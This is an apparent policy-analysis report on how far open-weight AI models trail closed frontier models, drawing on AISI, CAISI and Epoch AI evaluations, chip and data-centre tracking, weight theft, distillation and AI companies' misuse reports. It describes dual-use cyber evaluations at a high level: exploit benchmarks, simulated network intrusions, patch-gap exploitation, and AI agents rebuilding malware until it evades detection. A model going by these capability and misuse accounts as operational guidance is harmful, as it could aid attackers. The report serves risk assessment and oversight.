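Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag using a fixed index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon Ergo 175 days. The smallest lag was 64 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot.

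The lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro depends on the end date. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, but *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) had reported the model's release on 23 October, which would make the lag 52 days. Counting to 3 December, when Raschka wrote, gives 93 days, but that is the age of the best open-weight performance, which grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out. A table that mixes this age with lags measured at release will show changes that never happened.

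The formula also works only for scores that an open-weight model has reached. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, so the lag at 368 is not yet known. Survival models of drone purchases have the same problem with states that have not yet bought drones. An average over completed waits leaves out any long waits that are still running. Published lags therefore measure how long ago a leading model first reached today's best open-weight performance, which may differ from how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model.

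### Putting models and tasks on one scale

Evaluators rarely run every model on every test, so they need a way to combine partial results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, borrows one from exam design called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and

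P(model solves task) = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the survival models. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The estimated abilities and difficulties are the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks.

The odds of success are the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it, and here they equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels, so the ratio of their odds depends only on their abilities. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten:

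ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

In May 2026 CAISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, a score of 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the errors are independent, the ratio could be from about 11 to 18.

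The practical effect of the gap depends on how hard the task is. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 has about a 61% chance.

Average scores make the difference look smaller. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve with chances of 1%, 50% and 99%. If GPT-5.5 has 14 times the odds of solving each task, its chances are 12%, 93% and 99.9%. The averages are fairly close, at 50% and 69%, because one task is too hard for both models and another is easy for both. In CAISI's results for translating software tools into other programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%, a difference of only 4.5 times the odds.

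The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking will get a middling score that describes neither ability. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and different weights would give a different estimate of the lag.

### Four lags for one model

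Evaluators have measured DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag in at least four ways.

| Tests | Closed model with a similar score | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose and reported | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI's narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI's benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| AISI's simulated corporate network | None (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

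The network result from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives only a lower limit on the lag. This is because Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before DeepSeek V4 Pro and was not the best closed model at hacking even when it was released.

CAISI's results on individual benchmarks help explain why its estimate of the gap is four times DeepSeek's. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests and scored 74% to Opus's 72% on science problems. It was far behind on the software translation test (44% to 60%), a set of abstract puzzles (46% to 63%) and difficult hacking challenges (32% to 46%). DeepSeek's report did not include those three tests. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, and it kept some of the tasks private.

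Public benchmarks may overstate a model's ability because its developer can train on the questions or on very similar ones. Several are also now too easy to distinguish good models from better ones. On one mathematics contest, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Anthropic's far stronger Mythos Preview scored 95%, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

In a comparison across 17 benchmarks, based on about 110 measured gaps, open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. For each benchmark, the comparison set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model crossed each one. Some of the difference between public and private benchmarks may not reflect capability. Testers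 who want to keep questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some closed developers may also have seen parts of the "private" tests, which would make their models appear to reach a score sooner.

Even two tests of hacking can rank the same pair of models in opposite order. In an earlier set of results from CAISI, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss outscored Claude Opus 4 on Cybench by 49.5 to 46.9, less than three months after Opus 4 came out, but trailed it by more than 24 points on CVE-Bench.

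### Hacking tests by the British and American institutes

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of software does without its source code. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background and little hacking experience, and the hardest eight are for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts per task. The second is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must break into step by step. AISI's main example, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

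On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. On the range, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. From these results and those for DeepSeek V4 Pro, AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months. Its estimate for models released between January and September 2025 was 6 to 10 months.

The narrowing is plausible but rests on little evidence. AISI tested only two open-weight models in 2026, and its 2025 results come from internal tests whose details it did not publish with the estimate. The lag estimates for the two periods also overlap at six to seven months. AISI treats its cyber range results as weaker evidence than its narrow task results because it has only a few ranges. When a model stalls partway through a network, testers cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for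 the next step or lost track of a long plan.

The estimate also came just after an unusual jump among closed models. No model had completed "The Last Ones" before April 2026. Then Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GLM-5.2 was four months behind the February models, but no open-weight model had yet reached the level of the April models, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its results when one would.

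The next test came within weeks, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns partial credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program. Full success means arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code on the victim's machine.

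Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models achieved it on 20 on average. The open-weight model's progress therefore came from partial credit, and it never reached the outcome that matters most to an attacker. The zero is unlikely to be due to chance. If the tasks were equally hard, a model with a 7% success rate would have about a 5% chance of failing all 41, and the leading models succeeded on nearly half.

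On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the network in one of ten attempts. If S means having completed the network at least once, the lag was less than four months, from April to the release of Kimi K3's weights at the end of July. If S means reaching step 28 on average, no open-weight model had done so, and the lag was still growing.

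Small numbers of runs make the lower threshold unreliable. A model with a true success rate of 20% will succeed in at most one of ten runs about 38% of the time, and in three or more about 32% of the time. Kimi K3's one success and Mythos Preview's three could therefore come from equally capable models, though the other results suggest otherwise.

Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with their outer filters switched off, to measure the most they could do. The tests therefore compare open models with abilities that ordinary customers of the closed models cannot reach.

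AISI's follow-up in December 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences. Neither model could complete the hardest range. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were published in November, about five months after Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, and AISI concluded that the gap was broadly unchanged.

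Moonshot could probably have made the gap smaller. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the model's training because it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Constantin reports that this lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. The lag depends on what developers choose to publish as well as what they can build, so the lag in hacking could shrink without any advance in Moonshot's technology if the company changed its policy.

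### Epoch AI's estimates

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months, or about seven points on the index. In May 2026 it estimated that the average lag since January had been four months, or eight points.

The change from three months to four is too small to show a trend. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a plausible range from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158.2. Both scores fall within Kimi K2.6's range, so its score alone is consistent with a lag of eight months or almost none. Some of this uncertainty probably affects all the scores together, so the range probably overstates the uncertainty in the comparison.

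The 17-benchmark comparison found that the gap had been growing since January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out. AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed over part of the same period. Both could be right, because Chinese developers have put particular effort into coding and hacking, which mathematics or puzzle benchmarks would not measure.

Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking. Barry and Lee, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best models in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, both from April. They caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

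This estimate puts open-weight models further behind than AISI's 4 to 7 months, but the two use different end dates. Epoch AI counted back from October. GLM-5.3 had appeared by mid-August, when Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on it. By the same scores, it was four or five months behind when it appeared. The same article reports that in Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed only two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That ranking covers only the models Z.ai chose to test.

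| Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
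| Barry and Lee, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months, counted to October |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | About 5 months |

GLM-5.2 trailed the best models by more in general ability than in hacking, while Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by more in hacking. Moonshot's removal of hacking material may partly explain Kimi K3.1 Pro's result, although the model's two figures also come from different testers. An estimate of general lag is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the specific ability of concern.

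Private companies that test models have sometimes found no lag. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, but CAISI found it clearly behind them at building attacks. All three could be right, because finding a flaw is usually easier than turning it into a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distilling stronger models may also raise ordinary benchmark scores more than the ability to build attacks.

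### What the tests cost to pass

Two models with the same score can differ greatly in price, and the cheaper one lets an attacker make many more attempts for the same money. Using each developer's advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 on narrow tasks that both models always solved.

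CAISI found a much smaller saving than AISI because it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model of similar ability (749 points to DeepSeek's 800). DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less on five of the seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The large savings in AISI's comparison partly reflect the high price of Anthropic's largest models.

These prices apply to people who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. An actor who wants no outside record has to run the model on private hardware, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about three trillion weights, is far too large for a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the best models within a year. The lag was thus probably several months longer for a person with a gaming computer than for a company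 with a server room.

### What the lag leaves out

The measured lag starts when someone outside the developer can test the closed model. Anthropic first offered Mythos to invited organisations in April 2026, eventually reaching about 200, and released a public sibling, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Raschka counts only publicly available models, so Amazon Ergo's 175-day lag runs from June. If Mythos Preview would have earned the same score as Fable 5, counting from April would raise the lag to nearly 240 days. Anthropic must also have had the model for some time before April. The unreleased models that found weaknesses in internet cryptography have no published score, so outsiders cannot yet measure a lag for their capabilities.

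Open-weight developers also have private models. Constantin's figures suggest that Moonshot may have trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that was better at hacking than the one it published. An open-weight release sets only a lower bound on its developer's capabilities, so a lag measured from releases is weak evidence of how far a Chinese company, or the Chinese state, trails the best American laboratories.

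Scores for both openly available models and the best models depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's ability. On CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without a special prompt that Z.ai recommended, enough to change its position among the leading models. GLM-5.2 also scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. AISI says its set-up probably slightly understates the best that open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

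Attackers may make that effort. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks only required a victim to visit a hostile web page. Unlike a lag in months, a test like this shows what the model can do for a given budget.

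A steady lag can also coincide with a rising level of danger. If C(t) is the ability of the best closed model at time t and the lag stays at L, then the ability of the best open-weight model is

O(t) = C(t − L)

If L stays at five months, open-weight models improve as fast as closed ones did five months earlier. AISI's results follow this pattern. The best open-weight model reached step 11 of "The Last Ones" in June 2026, and a month later Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and once completed the whole network. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro could match Mythos 5 on better-defended networks. The lag hardly changed over those five months, but a capability that no model, open or closed, had shown before April became available for download.

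It is less clear how dangerous any particular level of capability is. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos without causing the disaster that some people predicted when Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Lambert returned to the argument on 30 October, after a wave of serious software flaws came to light. He largely stood by it, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for what was coming. He noted that an attack needs several steps to succeed, so a working Firefox exploit is useless until somebody sets up a hostile site and victims visit it. The claim that GLM-5.3 reached Mythos's level is also doubtful, since it scores five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index.

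### Biology

There seems to be no comparable public series for biology. Epoch AI lists lag estimates for general ability, hacking and reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly (about seven months), but none for biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes sensitive biological questions, but it records only whether the model answered them and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. A model that gave fluent but useless instructions would get the same result as one that gave correct ones. CAISI's general science benchmarks include some biology, but they mix it with chemistry and physics, and one of them can barely separate the models any more. On that benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

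## Chips, computing power and other inputs to frontier AI

Evaluators can test a model only after it exists, and only if its developer lets somebody else use it. Analysts who want earlier warning track what a developer needs to train a model, above all specialised chips and the data centres that house them. These are physical, so they leave traces in company accounts, customs records and satellite images. The United States also requires export licences for the most advanced chips, which creates more records. A stock of chips is a sign of latency, much like a uranium enrichment plant. The owner could train or run powerful models but may be using the chips for something else.

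### Who owns the chips

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. By this measure, Huawei's Ascend 910C equals about 0.76 H100s, and Nvidia's newer B200 about 2.5.

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips mainly from sales. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. The method is probably least reliable for the many smaller buyers that account for the other half.

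The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You, 2026). Growth may have slowed further recently, but Epoch AI cautions that this could be a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not yet reported any sales of its new Rubin chips.

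Peak speed also understates how quickly the capacity to run AI agents is growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that an index accounting for memory and communication between chips grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A single licensing decision could change China's share. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Forecasts of how many chips a country will have are therefore as vulnerable to a change of supplier as forecasts of armed drones were.

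### Measuring a Chinese data centre from space

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. It uses satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on and around each building, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. One of the three zones had so few cooling towers that it probably holds no powerful AI chips. The cooling at four buildings in the other two zones could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

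They looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured traces around the fans to find out which buildings were running. Moving fans leave these traces because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. Three of the four buildings were operating. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's estimated chip sales to judge which chips would have been available to fill them, assuming four months from sale to installation. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents in total.

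Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% confidence interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which is 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity if the estimate for Colossus 2 is right.

The comparison covers two sites rather than whole countries. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but their search would miss any site that nobody has noticed. The national shares of 72% and 10% imply a ratio of about seven to one, half the ratio between the two sites.

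The images can also reveal a site before it starts running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows that crews began clearing land in October 2023 and that the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. The page projects that another building will open in February 2028, bringing the site to 141,000 H100-equivalents. A dated projection is unusually easy to check, and few of the missile forecasts were as precise.

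### More efficient training and cheaper answers

The computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling, which makes chip counts a weaker indicator of capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that greater efficiency lets more actors train a model of a given ability (the access effect) and lets each actor train a better model with the chips it already has (the performance effect).

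Suppose three developers have 100, 10 and 1 units of computing power, and training a dangerous capability takes 100 units. Only the largest developer can reach it. If training becomes ten times as efficient, the capability takes 10 units and the middle developer can reach it too, while the largest can now do what would previously have taken 1,000 units. After another tenfold improvement, all three can reach the dangerous capability, but only the largest is at the frontier. Efficiency gains therefore provide a mechanism for Toner's distinction between fixed-capability and frontier targets.

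Pilz, Heim and Brown infer that the developers with the most computing power will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives them time to prepare defences before others catch up. Their argument depends on efficient methods reaching other developers. If a leading company keeps a method secret, its models improve, but access does not widen until someone else discovers or steals the method.

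Estimates of how fast the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls differ greatly. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate a fall of about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023, counting only the initial stage of training. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts it at around sixfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that works on AI risk, finds 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. A requirement that falls r-fold a year drops tenfold in 1/log₁₀(r) years.

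| Source | Yearly fall | Time until a capability that took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Epoch AI | 6-fold | 15 months |
| MIRI, low estimate | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, high estimate | 60-fold | 7 months |

A reader commenting on the MIRI analysis objected that its result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Both used a great deal of computing power to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less of it. This is a good reason not to use 60-fold as a measure of progress in the best methods. But the higher figures may still be useful for estimating how soon others will match a particular model, if that model was trained inefficiently.

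Running a trained model has become cheaper too. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

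The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another study, in which the cost of passing fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. All of these figures use the prices customers pay, which may be below the provider's cost. They also come from short questions with known answers, whereas hacking into a network takes many steps, any of which can fail.

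### Training-compute thresholds

Governments have used training computation to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2025 California law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms and considers computing power an insufficient indicator of what a model can do. The models below 10²⁶ operations would fall outside California's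 definition but could still exceed the European threshold.

Kaplan said outsiders had mostly guessed too high. One of them, Vladimir Nesov, had estimated that training the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After Kaplan's statement, Nesov halved the estimate of the hardware used to train them.

That exchange took place in a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), whose pseudonymous author called the news bad for any international agreement that relies on monitoring computing power. The author noted Anthropic's confirmation that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Nesov replied that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. If the most dangerous capabilities appear only in the largest models, a threshold could still catch them at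 first, but not for long.

Horinger helps show what 10²⁶ operations means in hardware. Its working chips can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second at their peak. Suppose that training uses 16-bit numbers, which halves the speed, and that the chips average a third of their peak. Then

time = 10²⁶ / (1.6 × 10²⁰ × ½ × ⅓) ≈ 3.75 million seconds, or 43 days

Depending on the estimate used for the site, the run would take 25 to 98 days. A data centre with 7% of Colossus 2's capacity could therefore probably carry out a training run as large as those behind most of the 2026 Claude models, if its buildings can be used together for one run. It might not produce an equally good model, because Anthropic's methods are not public. Colossus 2 could do 14 such runs in the same time. This matters because developers learn from many experiments, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the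 most important resource" for AI research.

Computation used in pretraining, the initial stage of training, is an especially poor guide to a model's capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

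### Rented and smuggled chips

Counting chips by location or owner can attribute computing power to the wrong actor. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many large systems are available remotely through cloud services, so a system's location does not establish who uses it. Epoch AI's list of record-holding data centres gives SpaceX as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user.

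Chinese companies can also rent computing power. Researchers have a reasonable idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but not of how much computing power it rents, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, written in May 2026. Cloud providers do not publish the figure, and the article reports no known case of a provider giving it to the US government. At that time, no rule capped how much a customer could rent.

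A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Licence applications should provide some of the missing data, at least from companies that comply. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres. If that is right, counts of chips inside China have left out a large part of the computing power Moonshot uses.

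Smuggling adds chips that no licence covers. Epoch AI's October newsletter cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed $40,000 each, that would be 75,000 chips. Their combined capacity would nearly equal Horinger's if they were all H100s, and would be more than twice Horinger's if they were all B200s.

An undercount of that size could change which Chinese site looks largest, but not who leads overall. Huawei's output depends on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with each chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. That would leave Huawei with about 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

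### Stolen weights and distillation

An actor can also obtain a model by copying its weights instead of training it. At one byte each, the three trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fit on one large hard drive and take under seven hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. A thief who copied a closed model of that size would gain the result of its training without buying any chips. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, lists 38 distinct ways to attempt such a theft. Data on computing power cannot reveal a theft, except perhaps if the thief suddenly offers a model that its known hardware could not have produced.

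Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, still takes chips, but it lets a developer skip much of the research that went into the stronger model. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, and of having access to Nvidia's export-controlled GB300 chips. The Decoder, which reported both accusations, said Moonshot had not replied.

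The public evidence for the distillation claim is circumstantial. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help, which could explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at building attacks than at general tasks, but Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking. The timing is possible but tight, since Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights about seven weeks after Fable became public. The claim about chips is ambiguous because "access" could mean smuggled hardware or hardware rented abroad, which the November rule did not yet restrict.

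Anthropic's own logs would be better evidence of distillation (training one model on another's answers) than any chip count, because they would show who sent the questions. But a distiller could still hide by spreading the questions across many accounts and intermediaries.

### The hardware needed to run a finished model

Using an open-weight model takes far less hardware than training one. The main requirement is enough fast memory to hold the weights:

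memory = number of weights × bytes per weight + working space

A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.13 terabytes of memory. According to an unsigned post on longform.social, such a server can economically run models of 0.6 to 1 trillion weights, which is consistent with storing each weight in one byte. At that size, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need three such servers, or 24 chips. Rounding the weights to half a byte each would cut that to two servers, with some loss of quality.

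A graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 48 billion model weights at half a byte each. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, billions of people could run models small enough for a personal computer. Epoch AI found that such models match the best models within a year, but it used tests of general ability, so the delay for hacking may be different.

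These numbers limit what input data can show. For states and large companies, chip and data-centre records can show who could train a frontier model within the next year or two, and roughly how many large runs they could carry out. A developer that wanted to perform 10²⁶ operations within a year would need about 9,600 H100-equivalents under the assumptions used for Horinger. At Horinger's cost per H100-equivalent, these would cost about $760 million. Few armed groups or criminal gangs could pay that, and a site of that size would be hard to hide from someone who knew where to look.

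Even for states, chip records can overstate or understate AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, so a country with many chips may have no frontier developer. A country with few chips can rent them or download a model.

Chip data are almost useless for tracking a small group that only runs already trained models. The 24 chips that could run Kimi K3.1 Pro amount to 0.03% of Horinger's estimated capacity, and the uncertainty in that estimate is thousands of times larger than 24 chips. Such a group could also rent the chips by the hour, and the only trace might then be an invoice in a cloud company's records.

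## Evidence of who uses AI models and for what

Developers of closed models usually have records of use that their investigators can read, so they can sometimes notice a weapons programme before it has produced a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and for missiles, including one with an intended range above 2,000 kilometres. The group fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. A record of missile owners or transfers would probably have missed this group because it was still developing its missiles.

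### Misuse that AI companies reported in 2026

Anthropic's report covers operations that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Area | Cases | Who was behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 5 | A Russian espionage group, a Chinese-speaking group that included students, two criminal groups, a lone activist |
| Influence operations | 9 | State bodies or officials of Russia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, private firms, party supporters |
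| Surveillance | 10 | Four in China, four in Iran, one in Mali, one commercial vendor |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | Three in China, two in Russia, one in Yemen |
| Biology | 5 | Countries withheld |
| Distillation | 7 companies | All based in China |

The report also covers scams, including a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, so the totals do not show how common each kind of misuse is or which country's users misuse Claude most.

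In the hacking cases, Claude mostly added speed and labour. The Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, used Claude to reverse-engineer network equipment software, guess where the flaws were, write attacks and test them on lab copies. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The Russian group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The activist, working alone, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, mainly European political parties and linked organisations.

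Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer shows who is behind it. If so, the spread of AI makes attacks harder to attribute, and a list of capable states based on the quality of their attacks will include more false positives. Anthropic's report is weaker evidence of how much Claude helped. Nobody can observe the same attackers working without it, so the claim that these campaigns would once have needed whole teams is the investigators' judgement. They also say that none of the operations depended on a kind of attack new to defenders, and that people still chose the targets.

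Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) found that AI was making attackers more productive at research, deception and writing malware. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) summarises the September edition, which names groups tied to China, Iran and North Korea. It also describes a criminal group, TeamPCP, that planned, built and ran a mass theft of passwords and other credentials in under six hours.

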